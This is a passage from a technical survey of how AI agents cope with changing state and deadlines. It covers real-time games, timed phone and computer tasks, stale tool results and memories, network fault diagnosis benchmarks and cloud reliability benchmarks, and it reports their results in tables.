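| World waits for the model | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
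| Real-time practice | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| + inserted states | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| + gradual speed-up | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.60 |

Real-time practice brought the largest gain. Inserted states helped a lot at 200 tokens per update but very little at faster speeds, perhaps because the model had too few tokens between updates to use what it read. The gradual speed-up helped mostly at those faster speeds. The researchers did not test the gradual speed-up without inserted states, so the table does not show how much those states contribute to the final scores.

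The researchers also looked at how the models lost in Frogger. The task was a round trip across the road, which none of the models had practiced. The table shows how often each model succeeded.

| Model | Every 400 tokens | Every 200 | Every 100 | Every 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained in a waiting world | 49% | 8% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Trained to answer within a fixed budget | 97% | 28% | 27% | 24% |
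| Trained with all three changes | 95% | 92% | 88% | 69% |

The model from the waiting world lost only because cars hit it while it was still thinking. The fixed-budget model always moved in time, but with a budget of 200 tokens or fewer, it made a fatal move in more than 70% of games. With all three changes and the fastest clock, the model was too slow in 19% of games and made a fatal move in 12%.

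These results show that a small model can learn when to stop thinking, but that it does not learn this by practicing in an environment that pauses while it thinks. They provide little evidence about larger models or work with real tools. Each observation in these games contains the whole board, so the latest one replaces all earlier ones, whereas a server's reply usually contains only part of the current state. Schneider and colleagues also acknowledge that they measured time in tokens rather than seconds, and that a training schedule cannot slow down the physical world.

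### Correcting an action before it takes effect

A program outside the model can also correct an action at the last moment. Chen and Wang (2026), in *One Step, Four Clocks*, tested agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. In one task, the agent has to click a moving balloon. They ran each task in three ways:

- In the paused version, the screen waits for the agent.
- In the replay version, the agent sees the screen change, but an action that suited the original screen still counts.
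- In the live version, the action has to be right when it arrives.

When the balloon moved at 8 pixels a second, Qwen3.8-27B succeeded every time in the paused and replay versions but never in the live one. The live attempts failed because it clicked where the balloon had been, not because it missed the deadline or could not handle the changing screen.

Chen and Wang then compared three responses to a change on the screen. The agent could keep its original action, start reasoning again from a new screenshot, or let a small program update the click position or the code it was about to type. The table gives Qwen3.8-27B's successes in 100 trials.

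| Change while the model is thinking | Keep | Start again | Update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balloon moves 2 pixels a second | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Balloon moves 4 pixels a second | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Balloon jumps once, then stays still | 0 | 99 | 100 |
| Login code changes once | 0 | 98 | 100 |

Starting again works if the world changes only once. If it keeps moving, the new answer is also out of date. At 2 pixels a second, the extra delay turned a hit into a miss. A second round of reasoning took up to 6.1 seconds, while the program took about a thousandth of a second.

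Each task needs its own program, and what it tracks has to be specified in advance. The program also can't help when the action itself becomes wrong. In another task, a trading signal reverses while the model is thinking, and the agent has to make a new decision. Inserted states might help there, because the model would read about the reversal before deciding.

### Deadlines on a simulated phone

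*GAIA2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tested larger models on everyday tasks with a running clock. The benchmark simulates a smartphone with 12 apps, including email, a calendar and a taxi service. In one task, the agent has to message the colleagues its user is meeting to ask who will order the cab. If nobody replies within three minutes, the agent has to order one itself.

Messages and other events arrive regardless of what the model is doing, and the clock keeps running while it writes. The harness adds notifications just before each call to the model, so a message that arrives while the model is reasoning doesn't enter its context until the next step. Some changes, such as a new product in the shop, produce no notification by default, so the agent learns of them only if it checks.

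The software checks the result by comparing every action that changes something with a list that human annotators wrote in advance. Details such as the recipient of an email must match exactly, while a language model judges whether free text is equivalent. Actions that depend on one another must come in the right order. A timed action may come up to 5 seconds early or 25 seconds late, so the agent has to order the cab between 2 minutes 55 seconds and 3 minutes 25 seconds after sending its messages. Agents can look things up any number of times without penalty. On 450 runs that people had also judged, the software's verdict matched theirs 98% of the time.

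The models date from 2025 or earlier, and none did well on the time-dependent tasks. Claude 4 Sonnet with thinking did best, at 8.5%. For GPT-5, more reasoning improved the results on ordinary multi-step tasks but made them worse on time-dependent ones:

| GPT-5's reasoning setting | Multi-step tasks | Time-dependent tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 31.9% | 5.2% |
| Low | 52.7% | 2.3% |
| High | 69.2% | 0.0% |

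When Froger and colleagues stopped the clock during the model's replies, GPT-5's score at the high setting rose from 0% to 34.4%. Slow replies therefore caused many of the failures, but the model still failed about two-thirds of the tasks with the clock stopped. Some tasks require several actions at almost the same time, which a harness that runs one action at a time cannot fully handle.

A model also has no direct way of knowing how fast it generates text. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) gives the example of a 200-token piece of code, which might take 4 seconds to generate on a data-center chip, 8 over a network connection and 20 on a home computer. It calls these deployment factors "invisible during generation". Inserted states partly solve this problem, since each one marks the passing of another interval.

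*CoworkerBench* (2026) objects that Gaia2's clock makes a model's score depend on the speed of the servers it runs on. In CoworkerBench's simulated workplace, every turn advances the clock by the same amount, whichever model is used. This makes models easier to compare, but by default it also removes the penalty for thinking too long.

Newer agents do better on a different set of timed tasks. *Words to World* (2026) includes 15 tasks with timing requirements in SimuHome, a simulated home that keeps changing while the agent reasons. Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 met all the timing requirements in ten tasks. Codex met them all in eight tasks with OpenAI's Astra model and in eight with its Sol model. The tasks are too few and too different from Gaia2's to measure how much agents have improved.

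Replies can also arrive out of order when an agent has several jobs running at once. In the overwriting experiments, the last value in the log was always the current one, but *Async-RBench* (2026) includes cases in which an older result arrives after a newer state has taken effect. An agent that trusts the latest message would then undo a correct change.

### When to call a tool again

When a user returns to a conversation after a break, the agent has plenty of time to think but may not know how long the break was. Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues call this *temporal blindness* in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025). Their dataset, TicToc, tests whether an agent reuses an earlier tool result or calls the tool again.

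It contains 1,864 conversations in 76 settings, from airline baggage rules to stock trading. In each one, the agent has already looked something up, and the user then asks a question that the old result could answer. Every conversation comes in three versions that differ only in the time before this last question. The typical gap depends on how quickly things change in that setting:

| Setting | Short gap | Medium gap | Long gap |
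|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, such as baggage rules | 3 minutes | 3 days | 3 months |
| Medium, such as hotel rooms | 3 minutes | 3 hours | 3 days |
| Fast, such as stock orders | 3 seconds | 3 minutes | 3 hours |

At least five people judged whether the agent should call the tool or answer directly in each version. The researchers kept the 3,016 of 5,592 cases in which people were fairly confident and agreed. They then scored each model by averaging two rates:

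score = ½ × (share of "call" cases in which it called + share of "answer" cases in which it answered)

An agent that always calls the tool gets 100% on one half and 0% on the other, so it scores 50% overall, the same as guessing.

The best score among 18 models was just over 55% without timestamps and still below 65% with a timestamp on every message. Most models called tools more often once they had timestamps, including when people thought the old result was good enough. The timestamps seem to have made the models more cautious in general while improving their judgment only slightly. Telling the models directly how much time had passed added at most four points.

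Models also called tools more often in longer conversations, even over similar lengths of time, so they may have used the number of messages to roughly judge how much time had passed. The Qwen3 models rarely considered the time, and fewer than 4% of their reasoning texts contained a timestamp.

A general reminder that time had passed had almost no effect. Detailed rules with examples considerably helped two OpenAI reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, but did little for most others. Training on 50 of the settings greatly improved five small models on the other 26, so models can learn this judgment. However, Cheng and colleagues measured the models against people's expectations and did not test whether the information had really changed. The models are also from 2025 or earlier.

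### Knowing the date without using it

A newer study, *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026), suggests that some models check the time and then ignore it. Agents received a conversation about a medical check-up on May 6, with notes on how to prepare. The user returns on June 5 and asks how to plan the evening. The check-up should be over, but the notes don't record whether the user went.

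Four models that show their reasoning called a clock tool in 105 of 112 such conversations. Su and colleagues examined 346 replies in which these models had the current date. In 342 of them, the reasoning mentioned that the appointment had passed, yet 116 of those 342 replies still treated it as upcoming, for instance by telling the user to fast. DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.5-397B produced 111 of these 116 replies, and the newer DeepSeek V4.1 Flash produced none.

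Putting the current date in the user's question reduced the error from 71 to 28 of 118 matched cases. A note with both the current date and an explicit statement that the appointment's date had passed reduced it from 73 to 0 of 123. However, over half of the replies with this note used words associated with a completed appointment, and in some the model may have assumed that the user had attended. The conversations are invented, and language models judged the replies.

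### Memories that a later message makes false

A fact becomes more doubtful as it ages, but a single event can make it false at any time. *STALE* tests agents on such events with 400 long conversation histories in which a later message implies that a stored memory is no longer true. In half of them, both messages concern the same fact, as when a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In the other half, the agent has to infer that one fact affects another, as when a user who cycles to work breaks a leg.

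The benchmark asks about each change in three ways. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the ordinary models, with 55.2% overall:

| Question | Same fact | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Does the user still cycle to work? | 92% | 69% |
| Since the user cycles every day, can you plan the bike's maintenance? | 30% | 14% |
| Can you suggest a commute for this week? | 71% | 55% |

When asked directly, the model usually recognized that the old fact was no longer true, but it mostly accepted the old fact when a question assumed it. GPT-5.4 scored 15.7% overall.

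One memory system, LightMem, found the new message for 78% of the questions that assumed the old fact, but still answered 99% of those incorrectly. The researchers' prototype, CUPMem, reviews old memories whenever new information arrives and marks those that no longer hold. With GPT-4o mini, it raised the overall score from 8.7% to 68%, although it answered fewer than half of the commute-style questions correctly.

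A broken leg heals, so the memory about cycling may be true again in a few months. The record of the injury therefore needs an expected end date too.

### How long a fact is likely to stay true

A timestamp shows how old a fact is, but the agent also needs an estimate of how long such facts usually stay true. Some systems therefore store an expected lifetime with each fact. *ChurnBench* (2026) tests a system that refreshes software license assignments after one day, prices after seven and contract terms after thirty, and never stores live usage figures. In *Evolve* (2026), a larger model estimates a lifetime for each fact it supplies to a smaller one, and the system refreshes an expired fact the next time someone needs it.

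*Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2026) uses half-lives, which it estimates from how often web pages change. A half-life is the time after which a fact has a 50% chance of having changed. If the risk of change is constant, the chance that a fact has changed after time *t* is

chance of a change = 1 − 2^(−t/h)

where *h* is the half-life. A mistake that costs ten times as much as a check, as in the earlier example of the changing fares, justifies checking once this chance reaches 10%, which happens after about 15% of the half-life. The table applies the same rule to three half-lives:

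| Half-life | Check after, if a mistake costs 10 checks | Check after, if it costs 100 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 4.6 seconds | 0.4 seconds |
| 7 days | 26 hours | 2.4 hours |
| 1 year | 55 days | 5 days |

Some facts change on a known date instead of decaying this way. The check-up on May 6 is almost certain to be upcoming until that date and certain not to be afterwards, so checking the current date works better than applying a half-life. Sometimes the harness can check for a change directly, as OpenDev does before an edit.

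Half-life estimates can also be wrong. In the web-page study, live sports scores at first appeared to change less often than financial news. Many of the fastest-changing pages had blocked the researchers' automated requests, so their changes weren't recorded.

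## Diagnosing faults in a running network

Some facts about a computer network change much faster than others. A router's configuration may stay the same for months, while its count of lost packets changes every second. An agent that diagnoses network faults has to use both kinds of information, and it often starts from a written complaint that may be wrong.

### What the agent can see

Computers on a network exchange data in small units called packets. Switches connect nearby machines, and routers pass packets from one network to another. When something goes wrong, an agent may have five kinds of information:

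| Information | Example | When it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket (a written report of a problem) | "Nobody in our office can open websites" | Only if someone updates it |
| Configuration | The addresses, routes and filter rules on a router | When someone edits it |
| Counters | The number of packets a router has dropped | Constantly |
| Probes | The result of a ping, a small message that asks another machine to reply | With every test |
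| Logs | "Link down at 01:10" | New entries keep arriving |

Network telemetry means the measurements that devices and monitoring tools collect, such as counters and logs. The agent starts the probes itself.

Even a network's configuration is too large to treat as a short list of fixed facts. Lin, Zhou and Yu (2025), in *An LLM-based Agentic Framework for Accessible Network Control*, estimate that a simple switch has more than 150 settings and a network of eight such switches more than 1,000. Layouts and policies also change between requests, so a description in an old prompt can be out of date. The paper's system therefore refreshes its copy of the network's state with each user request.

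### One incident, minute by minute

*Towards LLM-Based Failure Localization in Production-Scale Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an incident at Alibaba Cloud that human engineers handled. An agent would face the same decisions.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 01:08 | Monitoring software detects heavy packet loss in a data center |
| 01:10 | The link between routers B2 and A1 is "flapping", which means it keeps going down and coming back |
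| 01:11 | The link between B3 and A1 is flapping too |
| 01:12 | B2 stops answering pings |
| 01:15 | An engineer suspects a recent service update |
| 01:18 | The update history rules this out |
| 01:19 | Attention shifts to a drop in traffic |
| 01:26 | The engineers settle on B2 as the likely cause and start tracing traffic through it |
| 01:28 | The trace confirms that B2 is at fault |
| 01:30 | The engineers have isolated B2 from the network |

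The alert about B2's missing ping replies arrived 14 minutes before the engineers concluded that B2 was faulty. It was one of dozens of serious alerts, and B3 had similar symptoms. A faulty router often causes alerts on its neighbors, so B3 could have caused B2's alert. The engineers needed a new measurement, the trace, to determine which router was at fault.

### Three levels of diagnosis in NIKA

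Researchers can't break a commercial network to test an agent, so they use emulated ones, in which real networking software runs on virtual devices. *A Network Arena for Benchmarking AI Agents on Network Troubleshooting* (Wang, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) describes NIKA, a December 2025 benchmark of 640 incidents. These are built from 54 kinds of fault, from a broken link to an attack that floods a server with requests. The faults occur in five kinds of network, including a data center, a campus and an internet provider's backbone. The agent gets an instruction to look for a fault and more than 30 tools for doing so, but no ticket describing the problem.

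It has to answer three questions, which get progressively harder:

- Detection: is anything wrong?
- Localization: which device or part of a device is responsible?
- Root-cause analysis: what is wrong with it?

If a link on a switch has gone down, for example, the agent should report a fault, name the switch and the affected connection, and state that the link is down.

Wang, Cornacchia and colleagues tested three models on 150 incidents. They did two runs per incident, with the fault in a randomly chosen place each time. Their results are a baseline from the end of 2025, and much stronger models have come out since.

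| Model | Detection | Localization | Root cause | Tool calls per incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 19.0% | 5.5% | 5.5% | 11.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 74.0% | 36.0% | 22.0% | 15.0 |
| GPT-5 | 89.0% | 68.7% | 55.3% | 28.4 |

The detection scores are weak evidence that agents can detect faults. Every NIKA incident is supposed to contain a fault, so an agent that always reported one would score 100%.

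Only 0.7% of GPT-5's tool calls and 1.6% of GPT-5 mini's caused an error, usually because of a small mistake in a parameter. The models had more trouble interpreting the outputs. GPT-5 located 97% of link failures, which produce obvious symptoms, but only 58% of faults in which machines or links were overloaded. In some of the harder cases, it had evidence of corrupted data, overflowing queues and uneven losses, but its diagnosis was "link unstable" or "transient congestion", which describes the symptoms without explaining them.

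GPT-5 mini's tool use supports the same reading. The model tested applications, for instance by loading a web page, more often in failed runs than in successful ones. It apparently identified the relevant test but could not use the result. However, choosing the next measurement also matters, and GPT-5 made almost twice as many tool calls as GPT-5 mini.

As networks grew from about 11 to 27 to 101 devices, the agents' ability to detect faults stayed fairly stable, but they got worse at locating faults and identifying their root causes. On the largest networks, the agents made slightly fewer tool calls but read and wrote nearly twice as many tokens, since one command can return results for every device. Larger networks also had more devices that could be at fault.

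### Successful pings that hide a fault

*SADE* (Tseng, Bogahawatta and colleagues, 2026), a later study based on NIKA, describes a fault in a data center network with several central routers. Every ping succeeds despite the fault. The routers use a protocol called BGP, which runs on port 179, to share which destinations they can reach. A filter rule on one central router silently discards all traffic on that port, so that router can no longer exchange this information.

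Pings between machines still work, with no packet loss on any of the 70 test paths, because the other central routers carry the traffic. This live output is correct and current, but it shows only whether the machines can reach each other.

An agent based on GPT-5 never examined a router in this case. It blamed a client computer's settings for DNS, the service that turns website names into addresses. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, kept widening its search and ran out of turns without looking at the filter rules on the central routers. Tseng and colleagues' own agent, SADE, found the fault in four steps:

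1. It pinged between all the machines and found nothing wrong.
2. It ran a script that inspected every device and returned only the suspicious ones. The script flagged one router for a rule affecting port 179.
3. It matched this symptom to a family of faults and loaded the instructions for diagnosing that family.
4. It read the router's full list of filter rules, confirmed the block and submitted its answer.

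SADE also uses Claude Sonnet 4.6, so comparing it with Claude Code isolates the effect of the procedure. The researchers ran all three agents on 523 NIKA incidents, with at most 20 turns each. They scored root-cause analysis with the F1 score, which combines precision *P* (the share of named causes that are right) and recall *R* (the share of real causes the agent names):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

An agent that names two causes when only one of them is real has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.67.

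| Agent | Detection | Root-cause F1 | Runs with no answer | Cost per medium-sized incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIKA's agent with GPT-5 | 68% | 0.40 | 8.8% | $0.20 |
| Claude Code | 67% | 0.55 | 15.3% | $0.83 |
| SADE | 85% | 0.77 | 4.2% | $1.44 |

The procedure helped considerably, but SADE also had an advantage because its instructions describe the signs of particular faults, many of which NIKA injects. The researchers developed SADE on 108 other incidents, which covered 36 of the 54 kinds of fault. A real network could have faults that no existing list includes.

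Tseng and colleagues also found that NIKA sometimes fails to create the fault it records. In 39 runs on the development incidents, SADE got the lowest possible score 17 times. After the researchers made sure that each fault was present, it got the highest score in all 39. An agent loses points if it correctly reports a healthy network when the fault is missing, so the original NIKA scores may understate what the models could do. The size of the effect is unknown because nobody checked the full benchmark by hand.

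### Tickets that are wrong

Many of the same researchers then built *FaulT-Bench* (Tseng, Bogahawatta and colleagues, August 2026), a benchmark in which the ticket may be wrong. It has 200 scenarios on eight emulated networks. The software checks that each injected fault has taken effect before the agent starts.

| Type of ticket | Scenarios | The network | The ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct fault | 80 | Has a fault | Describes the symptoms accurately |
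| False premise | 72 | Is healthy | Reports a fault that does not exist |
| Wrong device | 24 | Has a fault | Blames a device that works |
| Wrong cause | 24 | Has a fault | Gives a mistaken explanation |

The researchers tested the same three agents, three times per scenario. A language model compared each answer with the truth, and the score was

outcome = 0.7 × accuracy of the diagnosis + 0.3 × quality of the explanation

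A fully correct diagnosis scores at least 0.7, and a completely wrong one at most 0.3. The table leaves out runs in which the agent gave no answer.

| Type of ticket | SADE | Claude Code | GPT-5 agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct fault | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Wrong device | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Wrong cause | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| False premise | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.85 |

A misleading ticket did little harm when the network had a fault. A stopped program or a missing route leaves evidence, and the agents followed that evidence even when it contradicted the ticket.

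The agents did worse on healthy networks, where SADE reported a fault in 24% of the runs it answered, the GPT-5 agent in 16% and Claude Code in 11%. They had usually disproved the reported symptom but kept searching until they found something harmless to blame. SADE's list of known faults may have given it more to blame. SADE also gathered better evidence for its reasoning on these tickets than the other two agents did, so careful investigation did not prevent the error.

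The harm from these false alarms depends on what share of tickets come from healthy networks. Suppose an agent finds every real fault but also reports a fault on 24% of healthy networks. If 20 of 100 tickets come from healthy networks, about 5 of its 85 fault reports will be wrong. If 80 do, about 19 of its 39 reports will be wrong, and engineers will waste almost half their repairs on healthy equipment.

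### Vague tickets cause more false alarms

Tseng and colleagues rewrote each false-premise ticket in five ways. In one scenario, four computers supposedly lose contact at random, for a few seconds, with their gateway, the router that connects them to other networks, but the gateway is stable. A "naive" user insists that the router is failing and gives its address. A "novice" apologizes for not knowing more and offers no explanation. The other versions change the user's confidence or remove details.

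| Version of the ticket | Agent reported a fault | Agent gave no answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original, in technical language | 17% | 5% |
| Naive user, sure of the cause | 16% | 9% |
| Naive user, unsure | 35% | 19% |
| Naive user, unsure, with no names or addresses | 47% | 22% |
| Novice, unsure | 31% | 11% |
| Novice, confident tone | 28% | 13% |

The first column of percentages counts only runs with an answer. All six versions describe the same healthy networks.

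The agents handled confident false claims better than vague ones. For the novice, tone alone made little difference. Results changed more when the user no longer named a definite cause, and when the addresses and device names were removed. An agent can test and reject the claim that a particular router is failing, but a report that "something is wrong with the network" contains no specific claim to test.

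Claude Code's answers depended most on the ticket's wording. It reported a fault in 7% of its answers to the confident naive user, 51% when the user was unsure, and 74% when the ticket also left out the details. In about half of the runs with the vaguest tickets, it used up its turns without answering. Across the whole study, 9% of runs ended without an answer, but they accounted for 23% of the cost.

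The tickets are invented, and in one respect they are simpler than real ones. A FaulT-Bench ticket about a healthy network was never true. In practice, a gateway may really have failed for ten seconds and recovered before the agent looked, which would make the ticket stale rather than false. A successful ping shows only that the gateway works now. The agent would need logs or counters from the time of the complaint to tell the two cases apart. (A false statement about the setting also matters in the later security tests, where it is in the prompt.)

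### Checking that the connection is back

NIKA tests diagnosis but not repair. *NetArena* (Zhou, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) includes tasks in which the agent has to fix the network. In the routing tasks, the agent issues one command at a time, and after each one the harness pings between every pair of machines and returns the results. The agent succeeds if all the connections work at the end.

In one set of results from the paper, a network has six computers and a router, and only 10 of 42 pings succeed. Five computers can reach the router but not one another, and the sixth can't reach anything. This pattern suggests that the router is not passing traffic between the computers' networks and that the sixth computer's connection has a separate fault. The router's table still lists routes to all six networks, so an agent that read only the table could conclude that everything was fine.

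NetArena also checks safety at every step. An agent loses points if it changes the configuration without solving the problem, even if it succeeds later. In one failure, a model assigned the wrong addresses and broke working connections.

In the published results, agents based on GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B solved 24% of the tasks on average, and none reached 60%. These averages also cover data-center planning and access rules for cloud services. The models are now very old, so the testing method is more informative than the scores.

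The harness runs the pings after every command, so the benchmark doesn't measure whether an agent would have checked its repair on its own. A network can also still have a fault when every ping succeeds, as the blocked BGP port showed. One of NetArena's own faults only delays traffic, which a ping test might not reveal.

Finding a fault is also easier than repairing it. *Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair* (Protogeros, 2026) tested nine models on 231 faulty configurations. GPT-5.2 scored 76.5% for locating the faults, but its overall success rate was 25.5%, and some repairs broke things that had worked. As in NIKA, the models did worse on larger networks.

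### Why BiAn does better at Alibaba Cloud

According to Wang, Cornacchia and colleagues, Alibaba Cloud's engineers use a system called BiAn, which located the faulty device with 95.5% accuracy over 357 incidents. GPT-5 scored 68.7% on NIKA. The difference comes more from the task and the surrounding system than from newer models, since BiAn also came out in 2025.

Alibaba's monitoring software picks the most suspicious devices, typically about six, and BiAn ranks them. A random guess among six would be right 17% of the time, compared with 1% in a network of 100 devices. Eleven monitoring tools have already collected the alerts, so BiAn doesn't have to decide whether a fault exists or which tests to run. Faults that cause no alerts are outside its scope.

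Wang, Zhang and colleagues then divide the work into small steps:

1. Separate model calls summarize each type of alert for each device.
2. Other calls check each device for seven kinds of abnormal behavior, such as congestion or flapping. Engineers defined these from ten years of experience.
3. A further call gives each device a share of the suspicion, and the shares add up to 1.
4. If no device stands out, BiAn drops the least suspicious ones and considers how the rest are connected and whose problems began first.

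BiAn runs the last step three times and averages each device's ranks instead of its scores. Suppose device A scores 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2 in the three runs, and device B scores 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7. B has the higher average score (0.47 against 0.43) because of one unusual run, but A ranks first in the other two, so BiAn ranks A first overall.

BiAn was 9.2% more accurate than the baseline method. If that figure and the 95.5% use the same measure, the baseline was already right about 86 or 87% of the time. In that case, much of BiAn's lead over the NIKA agents would come from the preparation that precedes it rather than from better reasoning by the language models.

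Some differences put BiAn at a disadvantage. Alibaba's automatic systems fix about 2,400 problems in a typical week and pass on only about 200, presumably the harder ones. A real network is also far larger and messier than an emulated one. But BiAn's developers tested it on their own network, with instructions they refine using past incidents, and they have not published the data. Nobody has run BiAn on NIKA, or the NIKA agents on Alibaba's incidents.

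FaulT-Bench gives some indirect support to the idea that a narrower starting point helps. NIKA's GPT-5 agent scored 0.94 on FaulT-Bench with an accurate ticket, compared with an F1 of 0.40 on NIKA without a ticket. SADE's large lead on NIKA also disappeared when all three agents had accurate tickets. The two benchmarks use different networks, faults and scoring methods, so the ticket may account for only part of the change.

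When Wang, Zhang and colleagues replayed the incident with router B2, BiAn ranked B2 first and B3 second after 28 seconds. The engineers had needed more than 18 minutes from the first alert to settle on B2. The comparison favors BiAn, because the engineers received alerts gradually, while the replay probably gave BiAn all of them at once. In tests during live operation, engineers with BiAn found the cause 20.5% faster on average than engineers without it, and 55.2% faster in high-risk incidents.

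A ranking can also be useful when its first choice is wrong, because the engineers can check the second device. They compare BiAn's explanation with the monitoring data and decide what to do. When an agent repairs a cloud service on its own, no engineer checks its diagnosis before it issues its next command.

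## Keeping a cloud service running while faults arrive

An online shop can consist of dozens of programs that constantly send one another requests. One shows the product pages, another stores the shopping carts and a third takes payments. Site reliability engineers keep such services running. *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications* (Li, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) describes how these engineers respond when something breaks. They detect the problem, find the program at fault, work out the cause, apply a fix, and check that the service has recovered.

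Customers keep shopping while engineers repair the service, and every repair changes the system the engineers are measuring. Restarting a program, for example, drops the requests it was handling and frees its memory. If the errors then stop, the restart may have removed the fault or only hidden it until the memory fills up again.

Identifying a fault is also much easier than fixing it without causing another. *InfraBench* (2026) includes a task based on a real incident at a university computing center. After a rebuild, a server's new identity no longer matched the central registry, and users could not fetch their data. Some agents saw the status "approved" and stopped without checking the underlying keys. Others corrected the mismatch but made another server unreachable. The strong attempts restored the service, but nearly all left the incident marked as open.

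### Diagnosis and repair in SREGym

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 90 problems on live systems whose applications run on Kubernetes, software that starts programs and restarts those that crash. The faults range from a missing setting to a disk that sometimes can't be read, and some problems involve several related failures. The agent submits a diagnosis and then tries to repair the system, without learning whether its diagnosis was right.

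The researchers also repeated the tests with noise, meaning brief crashes and resource shortages unrelated to the fault. Each cell below gives the result without noise, then with it. Unlike Claude Code and Codex, Stratus was designed for this work.

| Agent | Correct diagnosis | Successful repair | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% / 62.6% | 75.6% / 76.3% | 60.7% / 53.7% |
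| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% / 51.5% | 78.5% / 61.1% | 54.8% / 39.6% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% / 59.3% | 63.7% / 61.9% | 53.3% / 45.9% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% / 38.1% | 40.4% / 41.9% | 27.4% / 26.7% |

Noise made every agent worse at diagnosis. It had little effect on repairs except for Stratus with Sonnet 4.6, which often ran out of time.

Diagnosis and repair did not always succeed together. In about 12% of its runs without noise, Claude Code identified the fault but failed to fix it, and in about 15% it fixed the system despite a wrong diagnosis. Sometimes an agent recognized a symptom and applied a common remedy without understanding the cause. In other cases, it saw that the failure continued and tried something else. Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 averaged 3.8 repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.9 after a correct one.

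The next table gives diagnosis and repair rates, measured without noise, for each type of problem. The new types include hardware faults and failures that continue after their cause is gone.

| Agent | From earlier benchmarks (34) | Similar to those (43) | New kinds (13) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 74.5% / 71.6% | 81.4% / 79.1% | 38.5% / 74.4% |
| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | 70.6% / 83.3% | 62.8% / 80.6% | 33.3% / 59.0% |
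| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 76.5% / 66.7% | 78.3% / 68.2% | 25.6% / 41.0% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 42.2% / 46.1% | 46.5% / 44.2% | 15.4% / 12.8% |

Results for the 13 new kinds of fault are very uncertain. The share that Claude Code both diagnosed and repaired rose from 28% without noise to 49% with it, and it is hard to see how noise could have helped.

The agents tended to blame the first abnormal thing they found. In one problem, a database had the wrong password, so a program that depended on it kept crashing. Agents often blamed the program's low memory limit, even though they had also seen that the program could reach the database over the network but could not open a working connection, which points to a login problem. One agent mentioned the password command several times and still chose the memory explanation. Like the agents on FaulT-Bench's healthy networks, it had the evidence it needed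 but drew the wrong conclusion.

### A failure that outlasts its cause

Engineers call a failure *metastable* if it keeps itself going after its trigger has gone. A retry setting can cause one. In a hypothetical example, a limit on processor time caps a program at 100 requests a second, and users send it 80. If a reply is late, the program that sent the request retries up to three times.

1. A short burst of traffic brings in more than 100 requests a second. A queue forms, and replies start to arrive too late.
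2. Each late request goes out again. Once all replies are late, every request goes out four times, so 80 requests a second become 320.
3. The burst ends. Users again send only 80 requests a second, which the program could handle, but the retries keep the total at 320. The queue grows by 220 a second.
4. Five minutes later, 66,000 requests are waiting. An agent finds the retry setting and turns retries off.
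5. The program now receives 80 requests a second and answers 100, so the queue shrinks by only 20 a second. It takes 55 minutes to clear, and users see late replies for most of that time.

An agent that checks the service right after step 4 will see almost no improvement and may abandon a correct diagnosis. Restarting the program would discard the queue and restore the service immediately. Raising the limit would leave more room for the next burst.

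SREGym's metastable problems combine a trigger, such as a bad retry setting, with a limit of this kind. The limit produces no error messages, so an agent can find it only by reading the configuration. Agents reliably found the trigger, but none identified how the two interact. In one run, Codex found the limit and then dismissed the trigger as a side effect. According to Clark and colleagues, a proper repair removes the limit and restarts the application, but some agents restored the service by correcting the trigger and restarting, which would also work in the example above.

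In another problem, a setting makes programs clean up their memory far too often. One agent saw a delay of about 300 milliseconds between two programs, although the second program handled each request in microseconds. It concluded that a network rule was adding the delay and tried to remove it, but no such rule existed. It never looked at the memory setting or restarted the programs.

### Sixty faults in an hour

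SREGym presents one problem at a time, but *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) keeps a single service running for about 90 minutes, with around 60 faults arriving during the first hour. By the end of that hour, faults arrive four times as often as at the start. On average, about six are active at once, with a peak of 10 or 11. Some faults come from plausible code changes that passed the service's own tests.

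Every two minutes, the harness calls the agent and gives it the full history of alerts and its saved files. Nobody tells the agent when a new fault begins. Each fault lasts 4 to 12 minutes, after which the test software removes it. The score for a fault is

score = (a + ab + abc) / 3

Here *a* is 1 if the agent linked the fault's alerts to an incident, *b* is 1 if it named the responsible program and the faulty part, and *c* is 1 if it repaired the fault in time. Each is 0 otherwise. An agent that does the first two but not the repair gets two-thirds of the credit. The last column gives the average as a score out of 100.

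| Method | Alerts linked | Fault located | Repaired | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep-agent | 77.5% | 49.1% | 1.7% | 41.3 |
| Runbook (no language model) | 65.8% | 36.4% | 2.4% | 33.5 |
| ORBIT | 76.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 25.6 |
| ReAct | 69.4% | 7.9% | 0.6% | 25.4 |
| Claude Code | 37.9% | 5.0% | 0.0% | 13.4 |
| Codex | 23.1% | 3.9% | 1.1% | 8.1 |

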